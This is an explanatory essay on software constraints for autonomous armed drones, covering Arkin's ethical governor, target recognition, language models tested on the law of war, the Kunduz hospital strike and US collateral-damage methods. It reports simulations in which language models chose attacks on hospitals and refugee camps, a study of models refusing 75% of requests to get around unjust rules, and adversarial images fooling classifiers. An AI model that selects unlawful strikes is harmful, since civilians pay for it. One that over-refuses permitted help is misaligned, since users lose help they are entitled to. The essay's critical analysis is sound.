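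Arkin objects that such a network cannot explain or justify its decisions, and that the operator cannot reliably predict what it will do. Howard replies that people are also somewhat unpredictable and mostly rationalise their moral choices afterwards, so he sees no reason to demand more of robots. He adds that researchers are making progress on explaining what networks do.

Howard is right that soldiers cannot fully explain themselves, but comparing them with a network leaves out scale. An army can copy one network into a thousand drones, and all of them will make the same mistake in the same situation. Soldiers' mistakes vary more, and one soldier may stop another. A reviewer also cannot tell from an explanation produced afterwards how the network will behave in a new situation.

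A network trained on strikes that a force approved in the past will learn that force's habits, including any errors nobody recorded. There may also be few examples of some of the most important cases, such as a soldier trying to surrender to a drone. Machine learning is easier to defend when it answers a narrow question, such as whether a person has raised his hands, and a readable rule determines what happens next.

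### Language models that read the law

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, might avoid both problems because they can read laws and orders in ordinary language. They can already turn conversational instructions into flight programs. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes AeroAgent, which breaks a mission into simple flight actions while respecting no-fly zones and altitude limits. Another system, TypeFly, restricts the model to a small programming language for drones and produces a program in under half a second. But an altitude limit is much easier to follow than a rule about surrender because it is a number.

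Models usually refuse openly unlawful requests. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight models prompts that explicitly violated humanitarian law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that there were 322 prompts and that most of the models refused more than 90% of them. Mavi et al. found weaknesses when the requests used technical language or asked for code, as requests inside a drone's software might.

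Many language models also answer questions about the rules accurately. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Language models drafted the questions and people checked them. Average scores ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B, a small model, to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Guessing would score about 33%, since each question had three options. The models did worse on questions that involved competing values or ambiguity.

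High scores on this test are weak evidence of good judgment in a strike. One question describes an attack likely to cause 15 civilian casualties for a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. A model can select that answer without assessing whether 15 casualties would be excessive, as a drone would need to do. Other questions concern matters such as officers' financial disclosures.

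GPT-4o's results in a different test show that a model can know a rule and still break it. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 for each of three models. In each simulation, one model played six countries for 14 turns and could choose three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. Five of the actions were attacks on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. GPT-4o chose at least one of these attacks in about a third of its simulations, compared with two-thirds for LLaMA-3.1 and one-sixth for Gemini-2.5.

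Violations were rare as a share of decisions. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation out of as many as 252 actions, or about 1.4%. But even a small rate makes a violation likely over a long conflict. Across the models, the estimated civilian casualties from an average strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall calls these estimates rough, and the menu of actions he gave the models made unlawful attacks unusually easy to choose. Removing those attacks from the menu would be sensible, but it would mean going back to a hand-written prohibition.

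Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed legal test of newer models, *WARBENCH*. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models in January and February 2026 to recommend a course of action. Three military lawyers wrote the checklists for marking the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law on 92.0% of the opportunities to do so, and the other five large models scored between 75.6% and 88.5%. Three small models scored between 31.0% and 38.5%, and sometimes recommended strikes on hospitals with no sign that they recognised the buildings were protected.

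Three of the tested models, including the two with the highest scores, also served as judges. They may have favoured their own answers, so the ranking of the large models is uncertain. Such bias is unlikely to explain the gap between large and small models, because the gap is too wide.

That gap matters because a drone that loses its radio link cannot use a large model in a data centre and must rely on its own small computer. Engineers can make a model fit by compressing it, for example by storing each internal number in 4 bits instead of 16. Li and colleagues used a gaming laptop to measure the effect of compression.

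| Model | Legal compliance, 16-bit | Legal compliance, 4-bit | Seconds per decision, 16-bit | Seconds per decision, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 14.5% | 31.2 | 20.3 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 12.0% | 28.5 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 7.5% | 26.8 | 17.1 |

Compression cut decision time by about a third and compliance by more than 60%. Tactical quality fell by a smaller proportion, so a developer who tested only speed and tactics would miss much of the damage. Even the compressed models took longer than five seconds for most decisions. The models gave poor tactical advice before compression, and a small model trained for this task might do better. The study also found that models broke the law less often when they reasoned step by step before answering, but an engineer optimising for speed will want to cut the extra time this takes.

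A rule checker should also give the same verdict on the same facts. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, gave seven models 5,600 pairs of legal scenarios that differed only in which country was the aggressor and which was the target. They scored each pair from 0 (equal treatment) to 15. Countries in conflict or political tension scored 0.50 to 2.11 points worse than fictional or uncontested ones, depending on the model. Rewording the opening sentence without swapping the countries also changed the answers substantially. The tests used written legal analysis, not targeting, but a drone's judgment of a strike should not depend on the enemy's nationality or on how an officer phrased the order.

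Models may also handle exceptions badly. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models refused 75.4% of requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. In most cases the models discussed why the rule might not apply, but they often refused anyway. If this carries over to military rules, a model might treat the ban on attacking cultural property as absolute, much as Arkin's coded rule does.

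The safest use for a language model is probably to draft formal rules from the orders before the flight. Lawyers and engineers could then check the rules before loading them into a simple governor. Johns and colleagues recommend a separate compliance checker that passes uncertain cases to a human. If that checker is another language model, it may have the same faults as the model it checks. Checking each draft by hand takes time, so a force that wants its drones flying under new orders within minutes will have a reason to skip it.

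### What mathematics rules out

Some critics argue that no method of specification can fully succeed. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes drones that land on suspicious vehicles and read the programs driving them. A drone must use deadly force if and only if terrorists have tampered with the program. The code contains all the information needed and there is one right answer, but no algorithm can find that answer in every case.

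The proof starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a checker could always answer it correctly. A programmer could then write a program *D* that takes another program as input and uses the checker to determine whether that program stops when it receives its own code. If the answer is yes, *D* runs forever, and if the answer is no, *D* stops. When *D* receives its own code, the checker has to determine whether *D* itself stops, and *D* does the opposite of the checker's answer. That answer is therefore wrong, so a checker that is always correct cannot exist.

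The paper then applies this to the drone. For any program *B*, one can write a vehicle program that simulates *B* for as many steps as the vehicle program's input is long, and runs a harmful instruction if *B* stops within that time. Some input will trigger the harm exactly when *B* eventually stops, so a drone that could always detect such an instruction could also solve the halting problem.

This proves that every algorithm will fail on some programs, either by giving a wrong answer or by never answering. The paper leaves open how common such failures would be and makes no claim about whether humans could do better, so the theorem does not count against Arkin's hope that robots will break the law less often than soldiers.

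It also does not apply to the governor's own check, which evaluates a finite list of true-or-false conditions and always finishes. If a question cannot be settled in time, a governor can withhold fire. That avoids a wrongful attack, but in the paper's example it would also fail to stop a malicious vehicle from killing.

The theorem matters more for people who need to verify the drone's own software, because no general method can predict the behaviour of every possible program. Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers supply a specification and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets it. Manufacturers can do this by writing software simple enough to prove correct. But such a proof shows only that the software meets its specification, and the museum rule in that specification could still differ from the law.

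The authors also worry that governments will cite the theorem to excuse unlawful killings as mathematically unavoidable. This would be a poor excuse for most strikes, because the halting problem does not explain why a drone would hit, for example, a marked hospital.

### Rules for watching people

Arkin's governor restrains only lethal actions, so it doesn't check a command to circle a house for six hours with a camera. The design may encourage more surveillance, because a drone that is unsure of a target's identity can use further tactics to become more certain.

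Howard writes that drone operators often watch a target for many minutes or hours and get to know his wife and children. He uses this to argue that drone warfare is less dehumanising than critics think, but it also means the family has been under surveillance. Human rights law forbids arbitrary interference with privacy, though states disagree about how far that applies to military operations abroad. The law of war contains few rules about observation. Anyone who wants limits on surveillance would therefore have to set many of them as policy.

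Software cannot check a rule about purpose from the drone's movements alone. A drone circling a house could be checking for children before a strike or following a journalist. An officer would have to declare the purpose before the flight, and the software would have to attach it to the recordings so that nobody could later use them for something else. That limit on reuse has to be enforced on the ground long after the drone has landed.

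If a rule limits surveillance to two hours per drone, ten drones could still watch one man for 20 hours. To prevent that, the system must count the total time across all drones, which means recognising him each time. The force would then have to keep data that identify him in order to enforce a rule meant to protect his privacy.

A camera over a street captures everyone in it, so a rule limiting who may be watched would have to cover what the system does next, such as zooming in on a person, tracking him, matching his face or storing the images. The rule could let the system observe everyone briefly but track only people connected with the declared purpose, and require it to delete other people's images after a set time.

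Stopping is also a less reliable default for a camera than for a weapon. If the drone switches off its camera just before a strike, it may miss a child walking into the area. The software should allow observation needed to protect civilians even after the usual time limit, but prevent the force from keeping or reusing the images for other purposes. A force that counts identified targets will want to keep all the images, since stored video helps it find people later and can train the next version of its recognition software.

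## Supplying the facts the rules depend on

Even a rule that matches the law exactly can allow an unlawful strike if the recognition software mistakes a school bus for a military truck, or if a hospital is missing from the drone's map.

### From image to fact

In Arkin's design, the recognition software gives the governor a class for each object, such as "combatant" or "non-combatant", and a certainty score. Someone sets a certainty threshold for each class before the mission. If the threshold for combatants is 90% and the software reports one at 93%, the governor records the target as identified and checks the prohibitions. At 85%, the governor does not permit an attack, and the drone can keep watching or move to get a better view. The rules use only true-or-false statements, so they treat a target that barely passed the same as one at 99%.

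A cautious designer would set a high confidence threshold for identifying targets and a low one for identifying anything the law protects. If the drone treats a building as a hospital only at 90% confidence or higher, a building that is 60% likely to be a hospital counts as ordinary, and the rule protecting hospitals doesn't apply to it. The low threshold will sometimes block a lawful strike on a warehouse that resembles a clinic, so a commander who wants more strikes has reason to raise it.

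All of this assumes that the software can recognise targets accurately and estimate its own uncertainty. Arkin and colleagues admit that this is "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", though they expect machines to outperform people eventually. Their demonstrations did not test this assumption or show how the governor handles bad information, because the simulated aircraft identified its targets correctly and with confidence.

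### Recognition outside the test set

Arkin's group made that admission in the early 2010s, and image recognition has improved greatly since. It is hard to tell how well military systems work now, because armed forces seldom publish error rates from the field. The 2026 reports from Ukraine do not provide this information either, because nobody could watch the drones near Bakhmut choose their targets, and the evidence from Zaporizhzhia does not show how reliably the Russian drone recognised objects.

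Good results on one set of images may not carry over to another. In *War and Technology*, the military ethicist Shannon French describes an experiment in which three researchers trained a program to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. When tested on 60 new photographs, the program labeled an animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers had built in this flaw to find out whether people would notice it. Their subjects were graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, and French writes that far too many of them trusted the program until they learned what it was relying on.

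A program trained to recognise tanks from photographs of one training ground could make the same mistake and learn to recognise the ground instead of the tanks. More photographs from that ground would not expose the error, but deploying the program in winter might.

Deception makes this worse. Armies have always used camouflage and decoys, and image software can also make errors that no person would. French cites students at MIT who got a Google program to mistake a tabby cat for a bowl of guacamole and a turtle for a rifle. She thinks such systems work best on consistent images with few variables, such as mammograms, whereas in war the conditions keep changing and the enemy wants the software to fail. An error rate measured without an opponent is closer to a best case than to an average. Hiding a tank only deprives the force of a target, but getting the software to mistake a civilian vehicle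 for a tank leads to civilian deaths.

### Why most of the people flagged can be civilians

Even a recogniser that performs as well in the field as in the laboratory can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people in a town are combatants. If the recogniser flags 95% of combatants and 5% of civilians, it flags 19 of the 20 combatants and 49 of the 980 civilians, so only 28% of the people it flags are combatants.

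Overall accuracy is a poor guide to what happens to the people the software flags. The developer could truthfully call this software 95% accurate, since it classifies 950 of the 1,000 people correctly, but a program that called everyone a civilian would be 98% accurate.

If combatants make up a share *b* of the population and the software flags a share *s* of combatants and *f* of civilians, the share of flagged people who are combatants is

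*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is small, even a low *f* can produce more false alarms than correct ones. The table compares the town with a front-line trench. It also shows how a higher threshold might change the results in the town if it cut *s* to 70% and *f* to 0.5%.

| Place and threshold | Combatants per 1,000 people | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Combatants as a share of those flagged |
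|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town, original threshold | 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Town, higher threshold | 20 | 14 | 5 | 74% |
| Trench, original threshold | 900 | 855 | 5 | 99% |

In the town, the higher threshold removes 44 civilians and five combatants from the list of possible targets. A count of destroyed targets would reflect only the removal of the combatants.

About a quarter of the people flagged at the higher threshold are still civilians. For 95% of those flagged to be combatants, with no more than one combatant missed, the software could flag only one civilian in 980. That is a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, a fiftieth of the original.

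Gathering more evidence, as Arkin suggests, can help more than a stricter threshold. If the drone looked at everyone twice, flagged only those it judged to be combatants both times, and made independent errors, it would flag about 18 combatants and two or three civilians. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. A farmer with a hoe on his shoulder may look like a man with a rifle from several angles, so a second photograph could repeat the mistake. Arkin expects robots to carry other sensors, including acoustic and seismic ones and radar that can see through walls. A different kind of evidence is more likely to correct the first error, but it takes time to collect, and a force in a hurry may rely on the photograph alone.

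The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average. The software might flag 40% of the 100 herders in the town who carry rifles to guard their animals, but only 1% of other civilians. That would still be 49 people, 40 of them herders. Similarly, French would reject a medical system that made fewer errors than human medics but consistently underestimated one group's chances of survival. A reviewer should therefore ask which civilians the software wrongly flags, as well as how many.

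### What "95% certain" means

A recogniser is calibrated if its certainty scores match how often it is right. Of the objects it labels "combatant, 95%", 95% should be combatants. Software that is calibrated in one place can be badly miscalibrated in another.

Suppose the software's developers calibrated it on images that showed equal numbers of combatants and civilians. A score of 95% then means that the evidence favours "combatant" by 19 to 1. In the town, civilians outnumber combatants by 49 to 1, so the odds that a person with this score is a combatant are 19 to 49, a probability of 28%. For that probability to reach 95%, the evidence would have to favour "combatant" by 931 to 1, which the software would display as 99.9%. A 95% threshold that looked strict in testing would let the drone attack people who are probably civilians.

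Engineers can correct the scores for a different mix of people, but they need to know roughly how many combatants are present, which is often what the force is trying to find out. This correction does not help when people and vehicles also look different, as they may in snow or smoke. Engineers then need reliably labeled images from the place itself. A force's own strike records are a weak source of labels because its damage assessments contain errors too.

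A certainty threshold therefore means little without a record of where and when the developers calibrated the software, and on what mix of people. If the drone moves from the trench to the town, somebody should recalibrate the software before it flies, even though copying the old settings takes only seconds.

### Watchlists

The same arithmetic applies to a drone used only for surveillance. Suppose 100,000 people pass its camera in a week and ten of them are on a watchlist. The face-recognition software correctly identifies nine of the ten and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else. It produces nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so an alert is right only 8% of the time.

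Longer lists produce more false alerts. If the software has a one-in-a-million chance of confusing any two faces, a list of 1,000 names gives each passer-by about a 0.1% chance of a false match. With 10,000 names, the chance is about 1%, or roughly 1,000 false alerts a week. Adding a name places almost no burden on the force, but it can harm strangers who resemble someone on the list.

Published error rates can also measure different things. The 10% reported for Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, is a share of the people it marked, while the 0.1% here is a share of everyone who passes the camera, so the two are not comparable.

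A false match can also produce misleading evidence. If the drone follows a man for three days because of a false match, an analyst may later take the footage as a sign that he matters. If his name then reached a target list, the governor's input would identify him as a combatant, and none of its rules would trace that label back to the original mistake.

### The Kunduz hospital

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130U gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). Howard claims in his Dakota Digital Academy essay that a drone of Arkin's design, given the same task, "simply would not have fired at the hospital". He assumes that the drone's rules would include the coordinates of hospitals and that its software could recognise a red cross or red crescent on a roof.

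Both assumptions can be checked against U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016). The aircraft was supporting American special forces and their Afghan partners, and fired 211 rounds in about 30 minutes. The investigators counted 30 dead, while Doctors Without Borders (MSF, 2016) reports 42, including 14 of its staff. According to CENTCOM (2016), the US command for the region, the intended target was a compound about 400 metres away that the forces believed insurgents controlled.

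The hospital's coordinates had been on the military's no-strike list for almost a year, and MSF sent them again as the fighting spread. At least 35 people received them by email before the attack. But the planners left the list out of the plan for retaking the city, and The Washington Times (2016) reports that the aircraft's computers held the plan without the list.

The crew took off 69 minutes early to help troops under fire and missed the usual briefing. A headquarters emailed them the hospital's location, but the message never arrived and nobody checked that it had. Then a satellite radio failed. In Defense Daily's *Faulty Radio Communication Contributed to Deadly C-130 Attack on Afghan Hospital*, General Joseph Votel, who headed CENTCOM when it released the findings, explains that the crew would have received information about no-strike areas over this radio. The headquarters could have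 tried another route, such as relaying the information through another aircraft, but did not.

The hospital also displayed no red cross or red crescent. Its roof carried two MSF flags, and the investigators thought an internationally recognised symbol might have prevented the attack. The law protects a hospital whether or not it displays such a symbol, but software that looks only for the symbols would have failed to identify this building as protected.

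A drone with the same information as the gunship would therefore have had neither of the facts that Howard relies on, and it might have received false information. The controller on the ground, who could not see the hospital, told the crew that the Taliban held the compound and that the nine people visible there were therefore hostile. Arkin's group had not settled how the governor should weigh such a report against the drone's own sensor data. If the report had raised the certainty above the threshold, the governor would have recorded the nine people as combatants.

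Howard could make a better argument from the coordinates of the intended target. The crew had moved the aircraft to avoid a ground threat, which made its sensors less precise, and when they entered the coordinates they saw a field. They searched nearby and chose the hospital, about 300 metres away. Later, from directly overhead, a crew member entered the coordinates again and found the correct compound. When the crew asked what the target looked like, the controller described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate. That roughly fitted the hospital, so they kept to their first choice.

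A governor with a kill zone extending 200 metres from the coordinates would have blocked fire on the hospital, even without a no-strike list. With a radius of 500 metres, some other constraint would have had to block it. Arkin's design does not fix the radius, so the hospital's protection would have depended on the radius someone chose for that mission.

Howard's claim is much stronger if the drone had the list on board. A minute before firing, the crew sent headquarters the coordinates of the building they were about to attack, but the staff there did not plot them. Software could have compared those coordinates with the list almost instantly. According to CENTCOM, the military began loading the list onto aircraft before takeoff after the attack. That also helps human crews, and an aircraft does not need to choose its own targets to sound an alarm when its gun points at a listed building.

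The designers of a constraint layer could go further and keep the weapons locked until the drone confirms that it has a current list. At Kunduz, troops who had called for help would then have received an aircraft that could not fire. A commander in that position would want a way around the lock, and the list would be missing most often in emergencies like that one.

### Telling a fighter from a civilian

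A list of coordinates cannot identify people. Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist and an early critic of Arkin's project, objects that telling a civilian from a fighter requires understanding what they are doing and why, since the two may wear the same clothes. Discover's *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?* gives the example of an insurgent carrying a bomb and a schoolboy carrying books. A sharper image may not show which is which. Arkin includes this kind of discrimination among the "daunting problems remaining".

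Human Rights Watch made a similar objection when it called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Howard replies that research, rather than arguments made in advance, should determine what is technically possible, and that the difficulty depends on the task. The Brimstone missile has to tell battle tanks from passenger cars, whereas an autonomous sentry at a checkpoint would need much finer judgment.

The base-rate arithmetic supports his second reply. Where there are many tanks and few vehicles that resemble them, even imperfect software will raise few false alarms. His first reply is a fair warning against calling the problem unsolvable, but it is not a reason to field the drone before the research succeeds.

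Recognising the object correctly may not be enough. French retells the story of Michael Campbell, an American marine colonel in Somalia in 1992, whose superiors ordered him to destroy three enemy tanks beside a poor neighbourhood. As his unit approached, the turrets turned towards it. His men urged him to fire first, but something made him hesitate. Then the hatches opened and children climbed out. The crews had abandoned the tanks overnight, and the children had been playing in them.

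A recogniser would have correctly reported three enemy tanks with their turrets turning. The colonel may have noticed something odd in how the turrets moved, though the account does not establish what made him wait. One good outcome does not show that officers usually judge such moments well, and if the tanks had been manned, his hesitation could have killed his own soldiers. A drone operating alone could have waited without putting soldiers at risk, but it would have needed a reason to wait, and a rule that a correctly identified enemy tank is a lawful target does not provide one.

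Sharkey's objection is therefore strongest against a drone that hunts people in a town, and much weaker against one that attacks tanks in open country. But the same aircraft can do both. A force whose drone works well against tanks may add lorries to its target classes in a software update, and later the men standing beside them. Each addition means more civilians could be mistaken for targets, so the error rate measured on tanks no longer applies.

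## Checking and limiting each proposed strike

After the drone has identified a target and what is around it, the governor determines whether the strike may go ahead, with which weapon and from where. Arkin's group published this procedure as pseudocode, an outline of a program written partly in plain English. It runs only while the drone is authorized to use lethal force, some military necessity exists and a person has accepted responsibility.

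### The order of the checks

When the behavioural controller proposes a strike, the governor gathers the current facts and takes these steps.

1. It checks that the drone has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. It tests every active prohibition, and one that comes out true is enough to block the strike.
3. It tests the obligations. At least one must be true, or the drone has no orders to attack this target.
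4. It searches the weapons and release points for a combination that should destroy the target with an acceptable amount of civilian harm.
5. It passes the approved strike to the actuators or suppresses it. In the prototype, a drone whose strike was suppressed simply resumed its mission.
6. After a suppression, it reports the rule responsible to the planning software and the operator.

The governor evaluates each strike the controller proposes from scratch, using current facts. If an ambulance drives up between two proposals, the governor can reject the second even if it would have allowed the first. But the procedure has no step for diverting a bomb that is already falling.

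An early version of the pseudocode went straight from the search in step 4 to "Engage Target", although according to the accompanying text, a failed search should stop the strike. Arkin and colleagues later added an explicit branch for a failed search.

Another gap remained because the program reclassifies a surrendering or wounded soldier as a non-combatant only after a prohibition has blocked the strike. If no prohibition mentions surrender, a strike on a soldier standing in an open field with his hands up passes step 2, and the program never reclassifies him. The recognition software could prevent this by relabelling him at the start, but his life would then depend on that software rather than on the governor's rules.

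### The funeral in the cemetery

Arkin and colleagues tested the procedure in a simulation loosely based on a real event. An unmanned aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The controller proposes an attack, as it did in these tests for every enemy target it identified. The governor records that the aircraft has identified the soldiers and that they are inside the kill zone and near a cultural landmark. The last fact triggers the prohibition on attacking cultural property, so the governor suppresses the strike and reports the reason. It does not go on to check the obligations or search for a weapon.

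The cemetery was inside the kill zone, so a drone with no other constraint would have attacked. The governor blocked the attack because of the graves, and the funeral made no difference. If the same soldiers had gathered around a coffin in a field, none of the prohibitions the group published for this test would have applied. The software would have counted civilian mourners only in step 4, as expected casualties, and only if it could tell them from the soldiers.

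Attending a funeral does not make soldiers unlawful targets, so an attack in the field might have been legal. A force that wants to spare funerals would need a separate rule against attacking them and software that can recognise them.

### The convoy and the taxi

In another of the group's simulations, the aircraft carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12s (500-pound guided bombs). It finds an enemy convoy with a hospital close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy, but it falls under the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged," so the governor next searches for a weapon and a release point.

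The software rejects release points from which a bomb would damage the hospital, because the prohibitions apply to each release point as well as to the target. It also rejects those from which a bomb would damage the apartment building, since the convoy is not important enough to justify so much harm. It then finds a point from which a bomb would leave both buildings undamaged but might kill the people in the taxi, and approves the strike.

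The strike might have been lawful, but waiting could have been a feasible precaution. The prototype searched over weapons, targeting patterns and release points but not strike times, so it could not calculate whether the taxi would be gone in two minutes, or whether the convoy would be gone by then too.

### How the software chooses a weapon

The group invented figures for each weapon. These are the ones for a convoy of two to four vehicles.

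| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to non-combatants | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The radius for non-combatants is always twice the radius for combatants, which makes the estimate more cautious. For the bomb, the non-combatant radius gives a circle of about 1.2 square kilometres. A building 600 feet from the explosion would count as undamaged even though it is well inside that circle. A reviewer should find out whether the casualty estimate includes the people indoors.

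The software uses these figures to estimate the harm from each release point, then checks that estimate against the target's necessity level. This level ranks how important the target is to the mission and is not the legal concept of military necessity.

| Necessity level | No civilian harm | Low harm | Medium harm | High harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
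| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The table sets no limit at level 5, so a commander who puts every target at that level switches off this part of the governor without changing the software. The table also does not give the number of casualties at which low harm becomes medium. Even the group used its own labels loosely. It assigned targets in this mission to level 2 and called that "relatively low", then described the convoy's necessity as "moderate".

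The published search is flawed because it can accept a strike without checking whether another weapon would do less harm. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and finds the release point where that weapon does the least harm. If that harm is within the table's limit, the search stops. It tries a less effective weapon only if the harm is too great or every release point breaks a prohibition.

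Suppose a target is at level 2. The bomb has a 90% chance of destroying it with low harm, and the missile has a 20% chance of doing so with no harm. Because level 2 allows low harm, the governor chooses the bomb and finds the least harmful way to drop it, without ever comparing it with the missile.

That falls short of the principle behind this step, double intention, which Arkin and colleagues took from the philosopher Michael Walzer. The older principle of double effect excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, as long as they are proportionate. Walzer adds that the attacker must deliberately try to reduce those deaths as far as possible.

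The flaw may also explain what happened to the taxi. Under the invented figures, a Hellfire harms civilians only within 20 feet, so it would have spared the taxi's occupants unless they were almost beside the convoy. The group noted that no release point eliminated civilian casualties, but if the search stopped at the bomb, it could have shown this only for the bomb.

Defenders of the search can reply that weak weapons may need repeated strikes. If each Hellfire has an independent 20% chance of success, firing all four gives a 59% chance of destroying the convoy. Matching the bomb's chance of success would take 11 Hellfires. After the first miss, the convoy would probably scatter, perhaps towards the apartment building.

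Repeated missile strikes can still do less harm than a single bomb. Suppose the bomb would kill one civilian on average and each missile would kill 0.1. A force that fires up to 11 missiles, stopping when one succeeds, will use 4.6 on average and kill an expected 0.46 civilians. If each missile would kill 0.3 civilians instead, the expected total is about 1.4, and the bomb is the better choice.

The bomb may therefore be the right weapon, but the software has to compare it with the alternatives first. It could calculate the harm from every weapon, including repeated shots, discard any option with too small a chance of success and choose the least harmful of the rest. The result would depend on the minimum chance of success someone sets. A salvo of four Hellfires would qualify at 50%, but only the bomb would qualify at 60%, so a force that cared mainly about destroying targets could get the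 old result back by raising the minimum.

### How the US military estimates civilian harm

Armed forces already make such estimates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the American method. It applies to drones too. In a letter that Manes (2010) attached to a court declaration, a Pentagon lawyer wrote that the military generally treats weapons fired by drones the same way as those fired by other aircraft. The method is older than the governor's published tests, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2009 edition replaced a manual from 2007.

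An analyst begins by drawing a hazard area around the target and looking for civilians and civilian objects inside it. At level 1, the area is large enough to contain the effects of almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory. If it contains nothing of concern, the analyst rates the risk "low" and stops. Otherwise the rating is "high" and the analyst goes to the next level, where stricter conditions on the weapon make the area smaller. Level 4, for example, generally requires the warhead to explode underground or inside the target building. If civilians or civilian objects are still at risk, the analyst goes to level 5 and estimates how many people will be killed or injured, using data on how many people are likely to be there.

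A strike with a low rating still carries some risk, because at the first three levels the hazard area ends where an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound.

The American method also stops at the first acceptable answer, but it considers alternatives earlier than Arkin's search does. Before estimating casualties, the analyst must consider whether another weapon, or another way of using the same one, would reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission. Arkin's governor tries another weapon only after the first has failed. In the American method, the commander decides whether the remaining harm is excessive, or refers the question to a superior, instead of using a table.

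The method does not count people whose presence analysts cannot predict, such as passing pedestrians and drivers. A governor that uses the drone's live camera could count some of them, as the simulated one did when it included the taxi. The method also leaves out secondary explosions, in which a bomb sets off something else, and does not require an estimate for aircraft guns of up to 105 millimetres, such as Arkin's chain gun.

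Two of these gaps mattered in Mosul on 17 March 2017. Defense Daily reports that an American bomb aimed at two snipers on the second floor of a building set off explosives planted by Islamic State, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would not have approved it if he had known. A governor with the same information would have counted two combatants in the building and might well have allowed the strike.

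According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, most incidents of collateral damage come from misidentified targets. Estimating the harm around a target does nothing to prevent misidentification, because the estimate assumes that the target is the right one.

When a target may soon escape, aircrew or controllers on the ground can make a quick verbal estimate, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a degraded form of the method. Software could help most in these cases because it could do in seconds the calculations a trained analyst has no time for. Large wars would produce many such cases. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* warns that the scale and pace of such a war would limit what forces could do to protect civilians. But it also predicts that the enemy would degrade the information behind the decisions, and faster calculation would not restore that information.

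The method is still in use. A syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) describes a five-day course for analysts and cites an edition dated 31 July 2024.

### Casualty cut-off values

Until 2018, American commanders also used a number that resembled the limits in Arkin's table, called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Adams (2017) defines it as the maximum number of possible civilian casualties per strike within a decision maker's authority. A commander who expected more had to ask a superior. If the cut-off was zero, a strike that might kill three civilians could still go ahead, but someone more senior had to approve it. Arkin's table would block that strike if it would cause more harm than the necessity level allowed.

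Retired Air Force colonel Peter Gersten told Defense Daily how the cut-offs began. On 7 October 2001, a Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar. A military lawyer stopped the attack because the four people around Omar might have been civilians, and Omar drove away. Months later, the US command for the region held a conference to set the cut-offs in advance. Gersten said the main purpose was to answer lawyers and others who questioned commanders' decisions, so by his account the limit began as a way to get strikes approved.

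The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003 and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. It also varied with the target. Gersten said it was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

Gersten later helped run the campaign against Islamic State, and sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin at night to ask for a limit of 15. He said Austin left the decision to him "100 times out of 100". A limit does not restrain much if every request to exceed it succeeds, although having to wake a general may have discouraged weaker requests.

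The Pentagon dropped cut-offs because it found them neither effective nor useful. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that they had at least forced a discussion of how many civilian deaths were acceptable. Chris Woods, who directed the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower cut-offs led to less civilian harm. David Deptula, a retired general, argued that a cut-off of zero backfires because it prolongs the war and gives a group like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. A strict cut-off could save people near the targets but leave others under Islamic State for longer. A count of strike casualties would show only the first effect.

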